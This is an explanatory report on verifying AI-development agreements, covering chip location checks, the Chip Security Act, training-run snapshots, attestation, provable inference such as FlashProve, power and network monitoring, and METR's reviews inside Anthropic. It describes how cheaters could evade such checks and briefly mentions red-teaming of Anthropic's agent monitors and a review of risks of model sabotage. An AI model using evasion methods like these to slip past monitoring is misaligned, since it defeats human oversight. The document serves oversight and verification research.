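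maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, it would take about 17 milliseconds.

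The test can rule out distant places, but a late or missing reply does not prove that a chip has been moved. Network congestion can delay the reply of a chip that has not moved, and a chip that is switched off will not reply. A regulator would have to decide how many late or missing replies justify a visit. The owner gives up little privacy, because the result shows only the chip's general area.

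The method depends on keeping the chip's key secret, because if somebody extracted it, another machine could answer in the chip's place. Transformer reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, which already contain such a key. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a leading intelligence agency. They estimate that better-protected chips would take at least two years to develop, and then more than another year to make up most of the world's stock. A small secure processor that could be added to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

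These doubts matter much more for a treaty than for export controls. A smuggler who resells chips in Shenzhen probably cannot extract a well-protected key, but a government that wants to break a treaty might spend billions trying to.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking tool

American politicians took up location checks because of smuggling. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 high-performance chips into China in 2024. If one buyer had all those chips and they were as fast as the one in the first row of the table, they would be enough for four runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. When the article was published, the Commerce Department had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

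Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By October, Nvidia was describing the known diversion as insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

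Eight representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

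According to Infobae, the checks allowed by the bill include inspections, sworn statements by companies, and location signals from the chips. Signals are the hardest of these to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found in September 2026 that they are also the cheapest. If the department accepted sworn statements alone, it would not be verifying what companies declare.

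Inspections could also be weaker than they sound. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version passed by a House committee in March 2026 provides for "periodic" audits, which might give a smuggler time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the worry is reasonable, and the department could address it by making visits unannounced. The same version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and it must do so only "to the maximum extent practicable".

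The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that location features would make the chips less secure. Any added function does give attackers another target. The risk is smaller if the check uses an identity key that the chip already contains, and larger if the law leads manufacturers to add a remote switch. The bill does not provide for such a switch, so officials could find a diverted chip but not disable it. However, Foster plans a stricter bill under which each advanced chip would have to confirm its licence before operating.

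On 30 November 2026, before Congress had passed the Chip Security Act, Nvidia announced that some overseas companies renting out AI computing would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. A few days later, congressional leaders agreed to put the Act into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had yet to pass the bill in early December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

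Fleet Intelligence is useful for monitoring, but Nvidia is not independent, because it wrote the software and earns money from the customers it is checking. China would have even less reason to trust an American company's program, reporting to the American government, as proof that either country was keeping a treaty. A treaty would need location checks that both governments had examined and neither controlled.

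### What the three main reports assume

Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China, which agreed to hold an AI dialogue in September 2026, could check each other's compliance with an agreement. They assume that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars, and they want verification strong enough to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They also assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. With that much political will, they think verification is probably feasible even at short notice, because inspectors with enough access can make up for much of what the technology is too immature to do.

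The case made by MIRI's researchers is weakest where it relies on governments to let inspectors in. With permission, inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately, but governments have refused far less intrusive inspections for biological weapons. Fear of AI could grow quickly after a disaster, as MIRI's researchers may reply, but a disaster might also make each government more anxious to get ahead.

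Harack and colleagues assume that training spread over many sites works almost as well as training in one place, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. Even under these pessimistic assumptions, they are hopeful about data centre rules. Agreements to pool resources for a shared AI project can already be verified, because the participants can see what the project does.

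Baker and colleagues look for redundancy. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use separate devices that record the chips' data traffic or physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation and they all worked independently, the overall detection probability would be

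1 − 0.5^6 ≈ 98%

Real layers would be less independent than this. A government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and perhaps the recruitment of spies too. Baker and colleagues call the layers only "largely" independent, and they expect that cheats could get around the three technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. The other three all depend on people, so for now the six layers give only as much protection as considerably fewer independent ones would.

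The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for verification tools. The three reports agree that some of these tools have to be ready before a treaty is, because governments can write a register into law in months, but replacing millions of chips would take longer.

### Tools borrowed from the IAEA

Many of the IAEA's instruments measure radiation and have no use in a data centre. The agency's methods of collecting and comparing information are easier to transfer. Krawec works through three examples and rates how feasible each would be for AI.

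She gives the highest rating to a public database modelled on the IAEA's Open Source Information System. The agency's software gathers news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts, and updates the collection twice a day. It labels each item by country and facility, and analysts confirm or discard what it finds. An AI version could collect model releases, patents and information on computer hardware shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company, but its coverage would always be incomplete.

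Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than they must, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI companies already publish documents describing their models' abilities and risks, and Krawec suggests that they add summaries of their computing, known cases of misuse and the results of attempts to break their safeguards. The companies would choose what to include, so the reports would provide transparency but not verification unless someone could check them.

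The third tool is the itemised list of nuclear material that each plant must submit. The AI equivalent would be a confidential inventory of the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. Krawec rates this low because no international body has the power to demand it.

Her ratings describe how easily somebody could introduce each tool, not how much it would reveal. The inventory would reveal the most. A government hiding a cluster could keep it out of the news and out of its voluntary reports, but it would find it harder to explain why a factory's records showed more chips than its inventories did. Judging by Nvidia's new audits, the inventory may first be introduced through American export controls, which need no international body. Such an inventory would cover only exported chips, and the American government would see the results before anyone else.

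The IAEA's practice of comparing information from several sources would also work well for monitoring AI chips and data centres. An inventory, a power bill or a photograph is easy to misread on its own, but a false declaration has to be consistent with all three to go undetected.

### Uncounted chips, dispersed training and better algorithms

A register started today would miss chips already sold. Millions of AI chips were in use by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. They argue that a few companies made nearly all of these chips, and that sales records, new laws and intelligence work could locate a significant fraction. They do not say how large a fraction would be enough. If five million chips existed and governments found 99% of them, the remaining 50,000 would still exceed the 32,000 in the example. Old chips wear out, but better algorithms meanwhile make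 the remaining ones more useful.

Dispersed training is a second problem. Developers can already train one model across several data centres, as Google did with its early Gemini models. If this becomes cheap, a group of sites could matter even though each is too small to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors track chips wherever they go and monitor smaller sites. Harack and colleagues design their scheme on the assumption that dispersed training works. Neither report settles how small a site inspectors must visit. With a lower limit, they would also have to visit universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, and each visit costs money and uses up political goodwill. Scher and Thiergart admit they are unsure what computing will need monitoring in the future.

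Efficiency gains cause the same problem more slowly. Baker and colleagues' scheme covers activities that use thousands of chips for months. In the example, the run needs about 1,200 chips after three years and 400 after four, by which time the scheme no longer covers it. Baker and colleagues accept that no verification system can keep a given capability out of reach forever. They argue that the purpose of verification is to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand each new danger and prepare defences before the capability spreads. If governments need more time, they could also limit chip production or large experiments on algorithms, though both measures would have serious drawbacks.

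This is a sensible aim, and whoever has the most chips also benefits from better algorithms and so tends to stay ahead. But it works only if a defence exists and governments can build it in time. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous once it was five years behind the best models. Efficiency might also more than triple each year if AI systems take over part of the research, which would bring forward the dates above.

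Counting chips helps least with improvements made after the main training run. A limit on pretraining does not stop a developer from adding abilities through further training, which usually needs much less computing, or from letting a finished model work longer on each problem. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover both, and suggest keeping a dangerous model's weights under strong security in a few closely watched data centres. This would work only if the weights had never leaked, and they think protecting weights against the most capable governments could take many years.

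Some companies now sell chips specialised for running finished models. MIRI's *Summary* says these would probably be inefficient for pretraining, but that a determined state might manage to use them anyway. Most other AI chips can both train and run models, so counting chips at their registered locations does not show whether they are running models for customers or training a forbidden one.

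## Checking what AI chips have computed

Once inspectors have found and counted the chips, they still have to learn what the chips have computed. The developer could settle this by handing over its weights, data and code, but it would be especially reluctant to show them to a foreign inspector.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check whether a training run followed agreed rules without revealing the developer's model, data or hyperparameters. (Chinchilla is a language model that took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train.) The scheme is meant for a developer that would like to break the rules, but only if it can still appear to comply.

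### Snapshots, records and re-runs

When many chips train a large model together, each holds a slice of the weights, which changes at every training step. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) freezes the chip at random moments, about once every ten days. If the timing were predictable, the developer could swap in innocuous weights just before each snapshot. The firmware copies the slice to the developer's own storage and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Changing even one digit of the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same hash. The firmware then stores the hash where the developer cannot alter it, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.

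The developer also keeps a record of every training run, including the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. At first the verifier receives only hashes of the record, which commit the developer to one version without revealing its contents.

Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They compare serial numbers with the register, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer has to match each hash to a training record.

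To test a record, the two sides load it into a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks that the record matches the hashes supplied earlier and picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. If the record passes, the cluster can then check whether the run broke the rule, for example by adding up its compute or searching the data for code used in cyberattacks. The verifier learns the verdict without seeing the data.

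The number of inspections is manageable for large runs. If 32,000 of a country's million chips take part in a forbidden run, each has a 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30), or 95%, chance of recording at least one snapshot in 30 days. A chip picked at random therefore holds evidence with a probability of

0.032 × 0.95 ≈ 3%

and examining 75 chips gives a 90% chance of finding some. Snapshots from before the run crossed the limit prove nothing, because the developer might have stopped there, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit. Shavit estimated that policing runs of 10^25 FLOP across 10 million chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

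A larger gap is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Until researchers find a simple way to do so, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would apply only to the rest.

### Why honest re-runs do not match

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips split each sum among many small processors, which may combine their results in a different order each time. Every training step builds on the one before, so the results of two copies of the same run gradually diverge, even if nobody has tampered with either.

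Restarting from the developer's own checkpoints keeps the drift small. The verifier accepts a segment if

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the recomputed one, the bars measure the distance between them, and ε is the tolerance. The verifier can choose ε by repeating some segments many times and measuring how far the honest results spread.

A tight tolerance produces false accusations. If each honest segment has a 1% chance of failing, a verifier who tests 100 of them has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. A loose tolerance lets the developer push the weights slightly in a forbidden direction during every segment. Each re-run starts from a checkpoint that already contains the earlier pushes, so no single comparison would show their combined effect.

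A verifier has to repeat more of the computation when less of the record is false. By the IAEA's sampling formula, re-running 23 of 1,000 segments gives a 90% chance of catching a developer who has faked 100 of them. If the developer has faked only ten, the verifier has to re-run 206 for the same chance, using about a fifth of the compute of the original run. Shavit warns that developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

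### Proving what data went into a model

Shavit borrowed the re-run test from "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model, and other researchers have since found ways to fool it. Verifying an arms-control agreement is harder than proving ownership of a model, because the cheater knows the true training record and may spend more on forging another than the original run cost.

Some forgeries are easy to block. The developer might falsely claim that a snapshot shows a model's random starting weights, or report one long training run as several short ones. Requiring every run to start from weights produced by a public random-number generator would expose both. The verifier could also require the developer to commit to its data and settings before training begins. The developer could not then design a false record to end at a particular snapshot, because the snapshot would not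 exist yet.

Committing in advance does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts become part of the training data. This is a serious limitation because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Shavit also suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger cannot know every test the record must pass.

Later in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested a check that requires less computation. A model usually does slightly better on examples it has just seen, and the effect fades as training continues. A verifier can run each checkpoint on the data the developer says was used just before it and look for this temporary improvement. If the improvement is missing, the developer has probably substituted other data. The check worked on small language models, but it would be less likely to reveal a small amount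 of extra data the developer left out of the record.

Verifiers can also re-run a model's answers, which takes far less computing than re-running its training. *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by the independent researcher Liang Song, notes that this works well if the verifier has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. Customers of a closed model have none of these, but a trusted cluster could have them all. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes a prototype by Roy Rinberg that overcomes the rounding problem for answers. The report lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

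### Secure chips and sealed audits

Attestation checks which software a chip has loaded, without re-running the computation. Like a location check, it relies on a secret key stored in the chip. When the chip starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it is loading and signs the hash with the key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against a list of approved programs. Signing takes almost no computing, so most of the cost is in designing, buying and protecting suitable hardware.

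Some AI chips already do this as part of confidential computing, which also keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it. Companies have commercial reasons to want it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect model weights and users' data. But *AViD Workshop 2026* found that current versions are generally unsuitable for large-scale training or for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

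The verifier must also trust the chip's designer, which controls the keys, so rival governments would have the same difficulty with attestation as with Nvidia's tracking software. Researchers have also published attacks that defeat secure chips' protections when the attacker has physical access. A developer has that access to its own chips all year, so Shavit supplements attestation with inspections for physical damage.

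Secure chips could also let an auditor test a model without either side revealing its secrets. The developer supplies encrypted weights and the auditor supplies encrypted test questions, which might include classified material about biological weapons. The chip decrypts both only after attesting that it is running a program the two sides have approved, and it releases only the agreed result. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, presented this kind of audit at the AViD workshop.

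The two sides would have to examine the program closely. If it returned the model's full answers to unlimited questions, the auditor could learn a great deal about the model. If it returned only "pass" or "fail", the auditor could not see why the model had failed or notice a danger the test did not cover.

### Warheads behind a barrier

Arms inspectors had to solve a similar problem with nuclear warheads. A treaty requiring countries to dismantle warheads would need proof that the warheads were real, because a government could dismantle dummies instead. But a detailed measurement of a warhead's radiation would reveal its design.

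One answer is an information barrier, a closed box containing a detector and a computer. The computer checks the detector's measurements against agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. American, Russian and IAEA experts developed prototypes from 1996, and Britain and Norway later built their own. The weakness is that both sides have to trust the box. The host worries that it might record the secret measurements, and the inspector worries that it might show green for a dummy. Shavit's trusted cluster is an information barrier for AI and has the same weakness.

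In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method in which nobody records the secret measurement. The method compares each warhead with a template, a warhead the inspector has reason to believe is real, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile.

The inspector fires neutrons through the warhead into a bank of detectors. Before the test, the host secretly preloads each detector with a count that will bring the total to an agreed number if the warhead is real. If about 300 neutrons should reach a detector through a real warhead, and the agreed total is 1,000, the host preloads 700. A real warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about its design. A dummy lets through a different number of neutrons, so some of the totals don't match the agreed number.

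The host might try to preload one bank of detectors to suit a dummy. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random, after the preloading, which bank goes behind the template and which goes behind the other object. A cheating host then has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one test and less than a 0.1% chance of escaping it in all ten of ten tests.

In 2016 a team including Glaser and Goldston showed that the method worked on arrangements of metal cubes. No arms-control treaty has used it on warheads. The method also shows only that an object matches the template, so if the template is a dummy, dummies that match it will pass.

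### FlashProve and other cryptographic proofs

Glaser, Barak and Goldston took their idea from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In AI, the statement might be that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer.

Such proofs depend on checking a calculation with far less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. To check a claim that A × B = C, a verifier can choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

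A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes 10^12 individual multiplications, while the test takes 3 × 10^8. If C is wrong, the test will almost certainly detect the error when r is chosen at random. Full proof systems extend this kind of check to the whole calculation and use random numbers to hide the secret ones.

Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026. To use it, a model's provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. After the model answers a request, the provider uses the weights to generate a proof. Anyone with the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof can check the proof on an ordinary processor. Anthropic suggests in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that such proofs could help with "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements".

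The researchers tested FlashProve on a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 chip processed about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 MB, and checking it took 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Preparing the commitment, which would cover about 16 million requests, took 39 minutes.

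That is very fast by earlier standards. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an older system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve is about 5,700 times as fast, although the hardware may have differed. The company Attestable claims between 53 and 77 tokens per second with another model but has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* mentions a preprint that gives a speed of 150 seconds per token, but the claim is hard to judge because the preprint doesn't describe any experimental set-up.

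FlashProve still needed about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary software took to process the same text, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. A company that used 1,000 chips to serve customers would need roughly another 72,000 to prove every answer. An inspector would not need every answer, however. If a company had secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, demanding proofs for 300 random ones would give a 95% chance of catching it. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could produce those proofs in about 47 minutes:

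300 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 2,800 seconds

This makes occasional audits look affordable, but FlashProve is not ready for them. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and works on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because its checks require exact equality. Ordinary models use rounded decimals and often choose their words partly at random. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test of 192 answers from ordinary software, none of which matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. An honest company would therefore have to serve the whole-number model to its customers or use looser checks that give less assurance.

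Anyone can run FlashProve's checking software, so outsiders can check a proof without trusting Anthropic, provided the software is correct. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that a slow version of the checker is sound. The fast version agreed with the slow one in every test but has not been proven sound. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean proofs and the working code all match, so somebody would still have to compare them by hand. Infobae reports that Anthropic also warns that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

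Other researchers are working on the restrictions. *Sable* (2026) reports a proof for a sequence of about 4,000 tokens in 92 seconds on one chip, not counting the time to compile the software. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) covers models as companies run them, with rounding and random word choice, by proving only random samples of the calculation. In tests, Song's system rejected none of the millions of pieces of honest computation it checked.

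Because of the sampling, a company could get just under half of the computation wrong, measured by cost, and still pass every time at Song's default setting. Cutting this tolerance to a tenth would make the proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

These systems all prove facts about a model's answers, but verifying a pause or a compute limit would require proofs about training. Even if training proofs could match FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, proving every step of a run on 32,000 chips would take about 2.3 million chips for the same length of time. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are trying to extend zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of compute used in training, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

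### Power meters and network taps

A verifier who distrusts everything inside the chips can attach separate devices to the cables. These devices are cruder than proofs, but they don't run on the developer's chips and are less likely to expose the weights.

A network tap records or limits the data passing between groups of chips. When training is spread across several groups, each usually holds a copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, one set of updates at two bytes per weight is 2 terabytes. On a link that carries one gigabyte per second, each exchange would take 2,000 seconds, and 100,000 steps would take more than six years. The same link could easily carry the text of a million simultaneous conversations, which requires less than 100 megabytes per second. A verifier could therefore cap the links at a speed that lets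 the chips run a model for users but makes this kind of training impractically slow.

The cap would be less effective against newer training methods, which exchange updates less often. If the groups exchanged updates once every hundred steps, the exchanges would take about 23 days in total. A small model might also fit within one group, where the cap does not apply.

Power measurements can help distinguish training an AI model from serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then wait together for updates, so their power use tends to rise and fall in step. Power use in a serving cluster follows customer demand, which usually drops at night. At the AViD workshop, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp described early work on classifying chips' activity from power measurements. A developer could disguise the training pattern by running pointless calculations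 during the pauses, although this would waste electricity and slow down other work.

Reinforcement learning would be hard to detect from power measurements because the model spends much of its training generating attempts at tasks, which uses the chips in much the same way as answering customers' requests.

Another idea, which Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined at the workshop, is to test a chip's memory. The verifier could send enough random data to fill all the memory the declared program doesn't need, then quickly ask for a calculation based on that data. A chip that kept a hidden program in the same space could not answer correctly in time. Training usually needs several times as much memory as serving the same model, so the test might leave no room for hidden training. The approach might work on existing chips without new hardware, but it is still at the research stage.

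### A cluster that "only served users"

Suppose a developer claims that it used 10,000 chips for 90 days only to serve users, not to train models. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, the chips could have performed about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector could compare this capacity with the computation needed to produce the conversations in the developer's logs. Producing a token takes about two FLOP for every weight in use. If the model uses 100 billion weights at a time and the logs contain 10^14 tokens, serving accounts for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The remaining capacity of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP might have been lost to idle time at night or inefficient software, or used for training. Re-running a sample of conversations on a trusted cluster would confirm that the declared model could have produced them, but it would not show how the remaining capacity was used.

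FlashProve would give similar assurance about the answers if it could handle the model. But as Song states explicitly, a proof shows that somebody performed the right calculation, not which chip performed it. So the developer could have generated some of the answers on undeclared chips elsewhere and used the declared chips for training.

Snapshots come closer to testing the claim. The weights of a model that only serves users do not change, so every snapshot should match a slice of the declared model. A three-day training job on 100 of the chips would leave about 30 snapshots. If all the chips send their hashes to the verifier's server, the verifier would almost certainly receive some from that job. If inspectors read the logs of 100 random chips, they would have only a 23% chance of finding one of the job's snapshots. Snapshots could also miss a job that trained a small add-on without changing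 the main weights, unless the firmware captured the add-on too.

Attestation would show most directly whether the cluster had trained a model. If every chip attested throughout the 90 days that it was running an approved program that could not change weights, the cluster could not have trained a model unless somebody had defeated the chips' security or found a flaw in the program. The power and network records would not depend on the chips' security, and could probably rule out a large conventional training run, though not a small one.

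With attestation and snapshots on every chip, backed by outside meters, an inspector would have good reason to believe the claim as worded. But the wording leaves a loophole. The cluster could generate millions of attempts at programming problems and send them to a second cluster, which would use them to update the model's weights. The first cluster would have done much of the computation for reinforcement learning without changing any weights, and every answer it gave would pass a check by re-run or cryptographic proof. To close the loophole, the rule would have to define who counts as a user and restrict where the answers may go.

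### Unsafe models, bad rules and other clusters

A perfect record of what the chips computed would not show that the model is safe. An inspector might confirm that a company is serving the same weights that evaluators tested, but the evaluators may have missed something dangerous. Similarly, Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) notes that FlashProve can show which model produced an answer but not whether the answer is true.

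These methods also cannot show whether a government chose the right rule, since a developer could keep to a compute limit and still produce a dangerous model. The completeness problem remains unsolved too. The 10,000 chips might have done nothing but serve users for all 90 days while an undeclared cluster trained a model.

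## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

Chip records can show how much computing an AI company has done, but not how quickly its research is advancing or whether it describes its models honestly. To learn these things, an outsider has to see the test results of unreleased models and question the people who train them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done this at several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It relies on donations and takes no payment for the work, though the companies let it use their models for free.

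METR's *Featured Research* list starts with tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. For the next two years, METR mostly tested individual models around the time of their release. In January 2025, it argued that testing before release was not enough to manage the risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public can use it. The developer's staff may use a model for months before release and give it access to the company's code and computers.

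### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR (2025) received unpublished evidence from Anthropic: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Anthropic and METR each revised their drafts several times as a result. METR also examined Anthropic's redactions to the public version and found them justified on balance.

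METR warned that these practices would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. Anthropic wrote the argument and supplied the evidence for it. METR could find errors in what it received, but it had little chance of noticing a document that nobody mentioned.

METR's access then widened. In November 2025 METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals instead of one model at a time. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The employee found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. For a report published that May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers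 or acts. Each company received a private report and could approve which unpublished evidence went into the public one, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

Also in May, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger from AI systems that automate AI research, which appeared in the company's February 2026 Risk Report. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and its own earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before taking it over completely.

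Much of the evidence in that dispute was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the unpublished evidence as internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the full survey, which Anthropic had only summarised. METR had seen some of this material through other projects, and did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep it out of the report. The review shows that METR was willing to contradict a company it depends on for access. But the survey was too weak to establish how fast Anthropic's research was moving, even with METR's better reading of it. Three months later METR began to examine the company's test scores and training measurements directly.

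### Employee-like access for six people

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed that companies embed outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access.

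A reviewer who works by request has to know what to ask for, whereas an employee also overhears things, reads documents out of curiosity and learns which colleagues are worried. If the six really have an employee's freedom to look around, they might find a document that no one had mentioned to them and that the 2025 review would have missed.

METR has set minimum terms for publishing what it learns. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company may remove non-public information from METR's text. METR may then disclose the removal and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material.

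Six people cannot cover a company like Anthropic. The autumn assessment, which dealt with a single subject, took METR about 28 person-weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Six people who each work 46 weeks a year have 276 person-weeks, enough for about ten assessments of that size. If the company has fifty sensitive projects and one has a serious problem, evaluators who pick ten at random have a 20% chance of examining the right one. They could do better by following tips and rumours, which is the main advantage of working there every day, but a clean report would be little evidence about the projects they had not reached.

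Greater access also makes an evaluator a more attractive target for attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later methodically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies that open their unreleased research to outsiders still have reason to limit what those outsiders may see and take with them.

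### The autumn assessment

When Anthropic announced the embedded arrangement, METR staff had already been working at the company for two months on a separate assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

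Anthropic gave METR its unreleased models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It also shared internal surveys, staff numbers, counts of code written, figures for spending on AI agents, and measurements of training efficiency and compute. METR held about fifteen interviews and learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. The Indian Express reports that three of the recent unreleased models finished training between July and October.

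Anthropic declined a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics agreed beforehand. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records of their performance. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the company's best-informed people on measuring the acceleration, met the team often, collected data and commented on the analysis. Their help probably prevented many misunderstandings, but it also meant that the company's own experts prepared much of the evidence.

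Halfway through METR's review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the point, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The check would have produced a number, whereas company statements about safety are usually vague. A government that cancelled a treaty inspection halfway through would come under suspicion, but Anthropic broke no rule, because it had invited METR and could limit what METR examined.

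METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### About twice as fast

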